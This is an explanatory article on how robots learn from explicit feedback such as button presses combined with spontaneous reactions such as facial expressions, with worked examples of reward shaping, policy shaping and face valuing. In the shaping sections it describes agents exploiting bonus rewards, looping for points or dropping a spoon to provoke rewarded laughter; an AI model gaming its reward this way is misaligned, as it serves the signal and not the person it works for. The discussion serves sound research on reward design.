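# Combining people's spontaneous reactions with explicit feedback when they teach robots

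## Explicit feedback, spontaneous reactions and the reasons for combining them

Robots that work alongside people have to learn how each person likes things done. People can teach a robot deliberately, by pressing a button or demonstrating the task. They usually also smile, frown or pause in reaction to the robot, without meaning to teach it anything. Researchers in human-robot interaction have mostly studied these two sources of information separately, but some have tried to make robots learn from both together.

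Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, gives the example of someone making pizza with a robot that knows the general recipe but not that this person wants the pepperoni on before the cheese. The robot passes the tomato sauce at the right moment, and the person presses a "good job" button. Later it hands over the cheese too early. The mistake seems too minor for the "bad job" button, so the person presses nothing, but rolls their eyes and puts an ingredient to one side. A robot that learns only from the buttons has received one piece of praise and no sign of the mistake.

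The button press is explicit feedback, a signal the person gives on purpose to teach the robot. Ratings, choices between two behaviours, demonstrations and corrections are also explicit feedback. "Good job" and "bad job" are evaluative feedback, a type of explicit feedback in which the person judges the robot's behaviour as good or bad. The eye roll is implicit feedback, behaviour that the person does not intend as teaching but from which a robot can still infer what the person wants. Implicit feedback that other people could see or hear, such as a facial expression, a glance, a laugh or a hesitation, is also a social cue. A change in brain activity is implicit feedback but not a social cue. To use implicit feedback, the robot needs a decoder, a model that turns a recorded reaction into an estimate of reward, error or preference.

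Whether feedback is explicit or implicit depends on the person's intention, so the same smile can be either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that several earlier experiments had asked people to teach with facial expressions, which makes those expressions explicit feedback in the sense used here. They also warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may fake them to steer it. Speech is also hard to classify. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon points out that "good job, robot" in a sarcastic tone does not mean the robot did a good job, and she leaves open whether language counts as explicit or implicit feedback.

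### Learning from buttons

Explicit feedback is useful because its meaning is clear. If someone presses a "bad job" button, the robot's designer does not have to guess whether the person was pleased. The robot can use the feedback to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Alternatively, it can use the feedback to estimate a reward function, which scores how good an action or outcome is, and then try to maximise that score.

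Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, a method that many later studies build on. The agent keeps a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much reward the person would give for action a in situation s. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the person then presses a key to give feedback, the program adjusts the model to shrink the gap between the prediction and that feedback. If the person presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the person may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone assume that a trainer judging an action already has its consequences in mind, so the agent does not add up future rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does. Because people take time to respond, the program spreads the credit for a press over several recent actions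 when actions follow one another quickly. In a simulated driving task with an action about every 150 milliseconds, it credited whatever the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the automated methods in the comparison cleared five or none. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In these 2009 results, human feedback made early learning faster but led to lower final performance than the best automated methods. That trade-off is still a good one for a household robot, which can't practice a task thousands of times.

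### Why the presses dry up

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that explicit feedback, such as button presses, annotations and comparisons, demands a lot of mental effort and interrupts the interaction. The problem is worse when the person also has to do part of the task. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that expecting continuous explicit feedback from someone in that position is impractical and can frustrate them.

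People also give explicit feedback less often as training goes on. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and said they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment in which 51 people could train a Tetris agent over the internet as often as they liked for a week. Everyone who used the standard interface had quit by the fifteenth block of 200 moves. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the pattern as copious feedback early in training and very sparse feedback after that.

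The decline does not appear in every study. Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 71 people play six short games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot as their teammate. The median rate of feedback was about four presses a minute, with no clear fall from the first game to the last. The robot's reminders to give feedback did become less effective, as people pressed at a rate of about 20 a minute in the ten seconds after the first reminder and 14 after the second. But play lasted only about ten minutes, the robot switched strategy every two games, and the players knew it would not learn from them until later, so nobody had the chance to train it to a good standard and then give less feedback.

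That matters because the decline has competing explanations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) attributes it to boredom or fatigue. The doctoral dissertation *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) cites research suggesting that people stop once the agent satisfies them. Candon also told AIhub that the Space Invaders players gave little feedback because they were busy playing. And the person with the pizza kept quiet because the mistake was small. The record shows no press whether the teacher is bored, satisfied, busy or mildly annoyed.

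When people do press a button, they mostly give praise. In the Space Invaders study, 83.5% of presses were positive, and Akalin and Loutfi report the same tendency in other work. The robot may have mostly played well, or people may have let small faults pass. If they let faults pass, the button record would contain the least feedback where the robot most needs correcting.

### Learning from reactions alone

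People react whether or not a robot is learning from them, so reacting takes no extra effort. Cui and colleagues give this as their main reason for using reactions. They concede that a robot probably learns less from a minute of reactions than from a minute of explicit feedback, and that reactions may be harder to interpret.

Spontaneous reactions are hard to interpret for several reasons. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and people do smile at robots' mistakes. A reaction may follow an event after a varying delay, or come before it because the person saw it coming. Reactions also vary between people and cultures. It can also be unclear what the person is reacting to. Candon described to AIhub a recording of a player who looked confused and upset, apparently at something the robot-controlled agent had done. The game showed that she had just lost a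 life for the first time, and her expression had nothing to do with the agent.

Cui and colleagues built EMPATHIC, a system that learns from people's reactions without any explicit feedback. First, people watch an agent whose successes and failures the researchers know, and the researchers train a decoder to predict those outcomes from the watchers' faces and head movements. Then someone watches an agent that isn't given the reward for its task, and the agent uses the decoder's output to improve its behaviour. In the main test, the agent was a bus on a grid that could pick up passengers or hit roadblocks or parked cars. The researchers paid participants according to the bus's earnings, so that they would care how it did, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

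In the live test, ten new people each watched the bus for one episode while it updated its estimates of which objects were good and which were bad. It did better than a randomly acting bus in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring estimates that lead to the best behaviour. This is evidence that faces carry usable information, though random behaviour is easy to beat and ten sessions are few. A side experiment better shows how faint the signal is. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the meaning of the objects hidden and tried to rank the objects by value from the faces alone. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically reliable margin.

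The participants in the original recordings also sat in an isolated room with their attention on the agent, whereas someone who is cooking may frown at something other than the robot. Candon first aimed to learn from implicit feedback alone, but began combining it with explicit feedback after finding how much the correct interpretation of a facial expression depended on what else was happening in the game.

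### Three roles for a cue

Fusion means using implicit and explicit feedback together to learn one reward function or policy. A social cue can serve as an added signal, a prior or a confidence weight, and each gives a different result in the pizza example.

When the eye roll is used as an added signal, the robot treats it as separate evidence. The decoder turns it into a mildly negative judgement of handing over the cheese, and the robot revises its reward function using both the eye roll and the earlier press. The pizza-making robot of Candon and colleagues combines evidence in this way, although its implicit feedback comes from what people do with the ingredients, not from their faces. In that system, each kind of feedback has its own rationality parameter, which sets how closely the robot assumes a person's choices follow their reward function. A higher value gives that kind of feedback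 more influence.

When reactions serve as a prior, they give the robot a starting guess, which explicit feedback then revises. If the robot had recorded this person wincing last week when it passed the cheese early, it would start tonight with the guess that the pepperoni should come first, and a few presses could confirm or overturn that. A 2019 system by Zadok and colleagues, which Cui and colleagues describe, did something similar. It predicted when people demonstrating a task would smile and steered the agent's exploration towards situations where smiles were likely.

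When used as a confidence weight, the cue changes how much an explicit signal counts but doesn't itself indicate whether the robot behaved well. If the person had pressed "good job" while rolling their eyes, the robot would have given that press less weight. Candon's 2025 paper raises this as a question for future work, asking how implicit feedback could "qualify" explicit feedback. In Candon's story, though, a confidence weight would have no effect, because the person pressed no button when the cheese arrived.

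The choice of role also affects how much harm a bad decoder can do. Suppose the decoder classifies amused smiles as approval. If its output is used as an added signal, every such smile pushes the reward function in the wrong direction. If its output is used as a prior, the robot starts with a wrong estimate, which later button presses can correct if the person is still giving them. If its output is used as a confidence weight, it can give a button press too much or too little weight but cannot reverse its meaning.

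Candon also mentions using a reaction as a cue for the robot to ask for explicit feedback. The person's answer then clarifies what the reaction meant, but the question interrupts them.

Some evidence from live use suggests that combining signals helps. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) tested a system that combined facial movements and speech with users' feedback and the context of the error to detect when a robot had gone wrong. With 28 participants, it detected errors faster than a system that only responded afterwards, and people liked it better. The study compared two whole systems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the facial movements.

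### Measuring the teacher's effort

Combining spontaneous reactions with explicit feedback is appealing in practice mainly because it might save the teacher work. Researchers measure that work by counting button presses, timing the teaching, or asking people how demanding they found it, and these measures can lead to different conclusions.

In the 2013 Tetris experiment, some trainers saw a display of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. They gave 390% more feedback than trainers with the standard interface, but their agents finished about 30% worse, clearing 645 lines per game compared with 927. With so few trainers, the difference was not statistically significant. Other trainers saw a display of the agent's scores, and they trained for 220% longer in clock time and for 565% more moves. Trainers could set the speed of the falling pieces, so the increase in teaching time depends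 on whether it is measured in clock time or in moves.

How often people press also depends on things that have little to do with workload. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues told people in one experiment to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and in a later one to press if they felt it necessary. People gave feedback less often in the later experiment. In the Space Invaders study, people who got their reminder just before the robot tried something new pressed nearly twice as often in the next ten seconds as people who got it afterwards, but they did not rate giving feedback as any more difficult or distracting. The researchers asked only once, at the end of the session, so they may have missed a brief burden.

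Fewer presses do not necessarily mean less work. The person must still watch the robot to decide whether a press is worthwhile, and may think harder about each press if there are only a few. If the decoder misreads a face, the person may need extra presses to undo the result. Recording reactions to train the decoder also takes time, though it may be other people's. A low count may only mean that the person gave up early, so press counts are hard to compare unless the robots have learned equally well.

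## How two feedback signals are combined, with worked examples

Suppose the robot hands over the cheese, and the person presses "good job" while a camera records them frowning. The two signals about this action conflict. There are four common ways to combine them. The robot can add up the evidence as log-odds, add the signals as rewards, multiply the likelihoods of the signals under each possible reward function, or multiply probabilities of actions. All four can lead to the same choice in a case this simple, but they differ in what the designer has to know beforehand and in how badly the robot learns if the designer is wrong.

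### Adding log-odds

Bayes' rule is easy to apply here because the person either approves of getting the cheese now or doesn't. The robot needs each signal's reliability, which is the probability that the signal matches the person's actual judgement. Suppose the face decoder's reliability is 0.65 and the button's is 0.9, which is below 1 because people occasionally press the wrong button or press too late. These numbers are illustrative and assume that each signal is equally reliable for good and bad behaviour.

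A "good job" press is then nine times as likely if the person approves as if they disapprove (0.9/0.1). A "bad" from the decoder is about 1.86 times as likely if they disapprove (0.65/0.35). If the robot started with even odds, the odds of approval are now 9 to 1.86, or about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of "good" = prior log-odds + ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.65/0.35) = 0 + 2.20 − 0.62 = 1.58

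The frown lowered the probability of approval from 0.90 to 0.83. If the decoder had output "good" as well, the probability would have risen to 0.94. When the person presses nothing, as in Candon's pizza story, a frown lowers the probability more, from 0.50 to 0.35.

A cue can play any of its three roles in this sum. An added signal gets its own term, a prior sets the prior log-odds, and a confidence weight changes the reliability of the button. If the frown lowers that reliability from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability of approval falls to 0.7. Even if the frown makes the press uninformative, the probability only falls to 0.5.

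### Ten frames of one frown

Adding log-odds is valid only if the signals are independent given the person's actual judgement. This means that, whether the person approves or disapproves, an error in one signal must not make an error in the other more or less likely. The assumption is roughly plausible for a button press and a facial expression, but it is false for successive frames of a video. If the decoder mistakes a squint for disapproval in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

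Suppose the decoder classifies each frame separately and the robot counts each result as new evidence. After three frames of the frown, the probability of approval falls to 0.58. After four it is 0.43, so the frown outweighs the button, and after ten it is 0.02. At 30 frames a second, four frames last about an eighth of a second, so nearly any change of expression would override a deliberate press.

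The remedy is for the robot to count all the frames from one reaction as a single event. It can group, for example, all the frames within a set time after its action, and the decoder then gives one result for the group. The designer also has to measure the decoder's reliability on whole reactions, not on single frames. The robot then subtracts 0.62 once for all ten frames, and the probability of approval is 0.83 again. Pooling the frames may make the decoder more accurate, because it averages out blinks and blur. If the decoder's reliability on whole reactions were 0.70, the probability of approval would be 0.79.

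Counting the frames as one event slightly understates their evidence if their errors are only partly correlated. When the decoder's scores follow a normal distribution and any two frames have errors with correlation ρ, n frames carry as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten frames count as 1.8, and the total never exceeds two, however long the frown lasts. Two independent frames subtract 1.24 from the log-odds, which isn't enough to cancel the 2.20 from the button.

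Grouping frames does not correct errors that recur across reactions. Someone who frowns when they concentrate may do so at every step of the recipe, and four such frowns outweigh one press, just as four frames do. As the person presses less often, a robot that always adds reactions at full weight will gradually come to follow their facial expressions instead.

### Adding rewards

The second method treats both signals as rewards and adds them:

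r = r_explicit + λ · r_implicit

If the press is worth +1 and the frown −1, the weight λ on the frown determines whether the total is positive or negative. With λ = 0.28, the total is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and the frown has the same weight relative to the press as it does with log-odds, because 0.62/2.20 ≈ 0.28. With λ above 1, the total would be negative. The formula is popular because it is simple and works with any reinforcement learning program. When r_explicit is the task's own reward, the formula is a form of reward shaping, which adds an extra reward to speed up learning.

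A reward has a size but no measure of how reliable it is. The designer has to decide how many points a frown is worth, and the answer depends on the other rewards in the task. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that labelled the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". They tried label values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points. The best value was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger, even though winning either game earned 500 points. At higher values in Frogger, the agent could get stuck in endless loops when the labels were rare or sometimes wrong. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came close.

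### Why some bonuses are safe

These loops are an old problem in reinforcement learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates it with a bicycle on a short row of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. By repeating this, the bicycle can collect more than 100 points without reaching the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

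A bonus for smiles can have the same effect. If the robot drops a spoon and the person laughs, a decoder may classify the laugh as approval, and the robot can earn that reward again by dropping another spoon.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential:

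F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a situation's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of moves, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting situation. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in that situation loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. As Klassen notes, the same is true of the expected reward under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. For the bicycle, a step forward now gains 3 extra points and a step back loses 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added anything.

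Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A reward that depends arbitrarily on the person's reactions may therefore change which policy is best.

To use reactions safely in this way, the designer could train a model to predict how people usually react in each situation and use the prediction as the potential. The robot would gain points for moving from a situation where people frown to one where they smile, and lose them for moving back. Spontaneous reactions don't quite fit this method, because people often react to an action and not to the situation it leads to.

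A more basic limitation is that the guarantee preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward, even if that reward leaves something out. If the original reward only counts finished pizzas, adding cheese first and adding pepperoni first are equally good, and they remain equally good under any potential. The bonus may help the robot learn to make pizza in less time, but the robot can't learn from it which order this person prefers. Potential-based shaping therefore suits cases where the explicit reward is already complete and the reactions only need to speed up learning. To learn something the reward omits, the robot has to let reactions change which policy is best, which means a misread reaction can change it too.

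The speed-up also varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested the method on a humanoid robot and found that it made learning only marginally faster but much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which is useful when nobody knows how much reward a smile should earn. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit depends on the agent's initial Q estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential can increase the benefit without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

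### Multiplying likelihoods

A log-odds sum gives the robot a verdict on one action. To know what to do in other situations, it needs a reward function that explains all the feedback so far. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to find one. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options, and they assume that people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward. If the person's choice is c and the reward function is r, then

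P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. When there are several signals, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β, and favours the reward functions for which the product is large. Like adding log-odds, this requires the signals to be independent, in this case given the reward function, so ten frames of the same frown would distort it in the same way.

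Since r scores robot behaviour, each option must correspond to something the robot could do. Jeon and colleagues link praise to what the robot did and a reprimand to what the person had expected it to do. In the pizza example, suppose one candidate reward function gives 1 point for passing the cheese now and 0 for the pepperoni, and the other gives the reverse. A button press is correct 90% of the time with a β of 2.20, and the decoder is correct 65% of the time with a β of 0.62. Multiplying the likelihoods gives the cheese-first function a probability of 0.83, the same as before.

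The two methods give different answers when the person's preference is weaker. If the cheese is worth only 0.1 points more than the pepperoni, the same β of 2.20 gives the press just a 55% chance of being correct. The robot would then treat the press as weak evidence, whereas with a fixed reliability of 0.9 it would treat the same press as strong evidence.

It is harder to say what someone is choosing between when they frown. Jeon and colleagues apply their model to some behaviour that people don't intend as teaching, such as switching the robot off or lining up their shoes by the door. But people do these things to get a result, which usually isn't true of an eye roll. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not fit every type of feedback, and that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the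 same approach for six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, but not spontaneous reactions. To get around the difficulty, researchers can treat the decoder's output as a noisy "good" or "bad", as in the example above, or use implicit feedback that does consist of choices. Candon and colleagues did the latter with people's handling of the ingredients, fitting a separate β for each person's actions and button presses.

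### When the assumed rationality is wrong

Designers often set β to 1 for every type of feedback. In the pizza example, that would give both the button and the decoder a reliability of 0.73. The press and the frown would cancel out, so the robot would learn nothing from either.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm such assumptions do. Their program estimated how much a person valued each of four tile colours on a 10-by-10 grid. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop the agent. One version of the program set β to 1. Another first estimated β in a calibration phase, where people gave feedback according to a reward function already given to the program.

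In one simulation, the demonstrators were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the agent does as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 if it does no better than a random agent. Assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37, and fitting β reduced this to 0.11. A program with a perfect model of the demonstrators' biases achieved 0.05, but the margins of error were too wide to separate that from 0.11. When the demonstrators were instead too optimistic about their chances, fitting β did about as badly as assuming β = 1. A low β makes the program give the feedback less weight, but doesn't correct a consistent error.

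Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person chooses perfectly, their true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the program assumes. If they make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the pizza example, a misread frown makes the true reward function 1.86 times less likely relative to its rival if the decoder uses the correct β of 0.62, and nine times less likely if it uses the button's β of 2.20. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to choose a low β.

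A wrong β can also lead the program to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping decisions, but the default program assumed 1 for all of them. Using the correct values to choose what to ask for helped most in that case, because comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations. In another simulation, the program assumed 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more in that case.

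The researchers also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations under time pressure with slippery controls but had unlimited time for comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The improvement was clearest when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The researchers calculated their error bars from 35 trials, five per person. If they also treated the trials as independent in the significance tests, the p-values overstate the evidence, because trials from the same person are related.

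All the feedback in these experiments was explicit. The lesson probably applies even more to faces, because a face decoder is likely to be much less reliable than a button, and calibration is harder. People can follow a made-up reward function when they steer an agent, but they can't easily make their facial reactions follow one. Paying people according to the agent's score, as Cui and colleagues did, is one way to give them a known reason to react. Candon and colleagues have since found in simulations that wrong values of β also increase the error when the implicit feedback comes from people's actions.

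### Multiplying action probabilities

Policy shaping, the method that Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, does not convert feedback into rewards at all. It treats a label of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in a given situation. If the labels have a consistency C, which is their reliability, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is

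C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.9, one "right" label gives 0.90 and two give 0.99, while one of each brings the probability back to 0.50. This is the same as adding log-odds for each label. The program turns these probabilities into a feedback policy, π_F. It separately learns a policy π_R from the task's own rewards, and then multiplies the two:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

Griffith and colleagues used only one human signal, but a designer could add facial expressions by multiplying in a second set of probabilities. Suppose the robot's own experience gives a probability of 0.6 to passing the cheese and 0.4 to passing the pepperoni. The button gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the face decoder gives 0.35 and 0.65. The products are 0.189 for the cheese and 0.026 for the pepperoni, so after rescaling, the robot passes the cheese with a probability of 0.88. A source has more influence the further its probabilities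 are from equal, and none when they are equal. Because the human feedback isn't added to the reward, the robot also can't increase its reward by provoking smiles.

In the 2013 experiments, policy shaping was clearly better than reward shaping when the teacher labelled every action correctly. Griffith and colleagues measured each method's gain over an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. Policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping gained 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of the labels were correct, policy shaping in Pac-Man did about as well as having no teacher (−0.01), while reward shaping did much worse (−0.47). With labels on half of the actions and 80% of them correct, policy shaping did better than reward shaping in Frogger but not in Pac-Man. The simulated teacher made each error independently, which is easier to handle than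 a decoder that always misreads the same expression.

Policy shaping still needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent using an estimate of 0.55 learned hardly faster than it would have without a teacher, while an estimate of 1.0 made it learn faster than the correct value did. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that it can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. This seems to contradict the advice from Ghosal and colleagues, probably because the Pac-Man and Frogger agents received many labels and could also learn from the score, which let them recover from mistakes. Ghosal's program learned from five pieces of feedback and had no score to check against. A robot learning someone's preferences from occasional frowns is in a similar position, so the lower estimate is safer.

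### How much weight a biased cue deserves

So far the weight of each signal has stayed fixed. A simple calculation shows why it should change. Suppose the robot wants to estimate how much the person likes a certain behaviour, as a number. Explicit feedback gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy, with variance v. The cue gives an estimate with variance t and a bias b, meaning that it is wrong by b on average. If the robot gives the cue a weight w and explicit feedback the rest, and their random errors are independent, the expected squared error is

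(1 − w)² v + w² (t + b²)

This is smallest when

w = v / (v + t + b²)

If t = 0.1, b = 0.3 and a single button press has a variance of 0.25, the best weight for the cue is 0.25/0.44, or 0.57. Adding the cue to the press more than halves the squared error, from 0.25 to 0.11, despite the cue's bias.

If the person keeps pressing and the robot averages the presses, v falls to 0.01 after 25 independent presses about the same behaviour. If the robot still gives the cue a weight of 0.57, its squared error is 0.063, about six times the 0.010 it would get from the presses alone.

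| Presses | Error, presses alone | Error, cue weight fixed at 0.57 | Best cue weight | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.0095 |

By the fourth press, the fixed weight makes the estimate worse, so a biased cue should get less weight as explicit feedback accumulates. By the 25th press, even the best weight improves the estimate so little that the robot could ignore the cue.

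Averaging many reactions shrinks t but leaves b unchanged, so the squared error from the cue alone cannot fall below b², or 0.09. Three presses have a variance of 0.083, so in this example they give a more accurate estimate than any number of frowns.

A signal's weight should depend on the amount of evidence, not on elapsed time. In the reward shaping that Griffith and colleagues tested, the influence of feedback grew with each label and then decayed by a fixed amount per step. They had tuned this schedule for small games, and it did not fit a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled situations, which took much longer to learn. As a result, the feedback had almost no effect on learning in that version. Policy shaping, which needed no such schedule, still helped.

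The calculation also assumes that explicit feedback is right on average, which is doubtful if people praise too readily. If the presses are too positive and the cue is too negative, the two biases partly cancel, so the cue should get more weight than the formula gives it.

In practice the designer doesn't know the bias b. If they did, they could subtract it instead of reducing the weight on reactions. The robot can estimate b by comparing reactions with presses when it gets both, but that takes a fair number of presses. For someone who rarely presses anything, the robot has to use the average bias of other people, which may be far off for a person who frowns when they concentrate.

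## Face valuing: button presses that teach an agent to read a face

If a robot receives both button presses and spontaneous reactions from the same person, it can use the presses to learn what that person's expressions mean. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) describes an early system that does this. The agent learned which expressions tended to come before a button press, without being programmed to treat a smile as good or a frown as bad. In the hardest test, it needed 78% fewer presses than an agent without a camera. It is less clear how much effort this saved, because the user was making faces on purpose and the agent without a camera was a weak baseline.

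### The grip-selection task

The task is based on prosthetic hands, which need a suitable grip for each object. Each simulated episode starts with one object and the agent some distance away, at a "grip-changing station". The agent chooses a grip, moves to the object and grasps it. The user wants a grip as wide as the object. A perfect episode takes 11 steps, one to choose the grip and ten to reach the object. The agent acts every tenth of a second but can repeat an action, which gives the user time to react.

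The user watches the agent on a screen and has one button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of −5 and forces it to go back, step by step, to the station. The agent receives no other reward, either for grasping the object or for being quick.

A webcam films the user. Software locates 68 points on the face, and the agent uses the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth. For each of these points, the program lays four 10-by-10 grids over the image and records which cell of each grid the point falls in. This gives 9,200 yes-or-no features, of which 92 are "yes" at any moment. Similar expressions share many cells, so what the agent learns about one expression partly carries over to others like it.

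This agent observes only the face. It has no information about the object or even which grip it is using. The comparison agent observes the identities of the object and the current grip, but not the face.

### How a press gives a smile its meaning

Both agents learn with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. For the face-valuing agent, the situation is the user's face f, so the estimate is Q(f, a). After each step, the program adjusts it:

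Q(f, a) ← Q(f, a) + α [r + Q(f′, a′) − Q(f, a)]

Here r is the reward, f′ and a′ are the next face and action, and α is the step size. The parameter λ controls how much of each correction also goes to the immediately preceding faces and actions, which helps because people take a moment to press a button.

Since presses are the only source of reward and later rewards count in full, Q(f, a) estimates −5 times the number of presses still to come in the episode. The agent therefore learns to predict presses from the user's face. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead treats an expression as an immediate reward.

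Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and λ is 0. The agent has the wrong grip and the user's face is blank. The agent steps forward and the user presses the button, so the estimate for stepping forward at a blank face falls to −2.5. A second press in the same situation lowers it to −3.75. In another episode the agent has the right grip, the user smiles, and the agent reaches the object without a press, so the estimate for stepping forward at a smile stays at 0. After that, when the agent is at the station and the face is blank, changing the grip looks better than stepping forward. When the user smiles, stepping forward looks safe, while changing the grip would probably bring back the blank face and the risk of a press.

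Veeriah and colleagues observed the agent switching from one grip to another until the user gave a "go ahead" expression, and only then moving towards the object. The user usually looked neutral or sad when the grip was wrong and pleased when it was right. The method would work just as well with a raised eyebrow, provided the user raised it consistently.

The agent treats the face as the situation in which it chooses an action, rather than as an added signal, a prior or a confidence weight. Only button presses are rewards, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a smile should count for. The size of the penalty from a press doesn't matter much either, because there are no other rewards to weigh it against.

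Unlike Cui and colleagues' system, face valuing needs no separate recordings to train a decoder, because the user's own button presses provide the labels during the task. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2019) applies a similar idea to gestures. The robot detects when the teacher gives an instruction, such as pointing left, but is not told which action the gesture stands for. It learns this from the task's rewards and the teacher's "correct" or "wrong" feedback, pooled across every situation where the gesture occurs. It then uses the gesture to learn the right action in each of those situations.

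The face-valuing agent learns to recognise approval but keeps no record of which grip the user approved for which object. If an object comes back, the agent has to try the grips again and watch for a smile.

The master's thesis *Beyond Clever Hans* (Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah, 2017) retells the story of Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, because the questioner visibly relaxed at the correct tap. The face-valuing agent likewise depends on a user who knows the right grip and keeps showing it on their face, so it gets no guidance if the user looks away.

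### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, Veeriah and colleagues tested both agents with two, four or eight objects and two, four or eight grips, averaging each result over five runs of 15 episodes. The face-valuing agent finished faster in most of the nine combinations and needed fewer presses in the difficult ones. With only two grips, the agent without face valuing did better. Each object then has at most one wrong grip, so a few presses can teach the answer directly, while the face-valuing agent must first learn what the user's expressions mean.

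The second experiment used five grips and a new object in every episode. The table shows the average number of presses over five runs.

| Agent | Presses in 15 episodes | Presses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Without face valuing | 623.6 | 41.6 |
| With face valuing | 137.4 | 9.2 |

The face-valuing agent also finished in fewer time steps. An approving expression meant the same for a new object as for an old one, so what the agent had learned in earlier episodes still applied.

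### A weak rival

The agent without face valuing could not do this because it knew each object only by an arbitrary label, so what it learned about one object did not help with the next. Veeriah's thesis acknowledges that this agent could solve the new-object task only by trial and error. The 78% reduction therefore compares an agent that had useful information with one that had none. A fairer comparison would have used an agent that observed each object's width and could learn a general rule from it.

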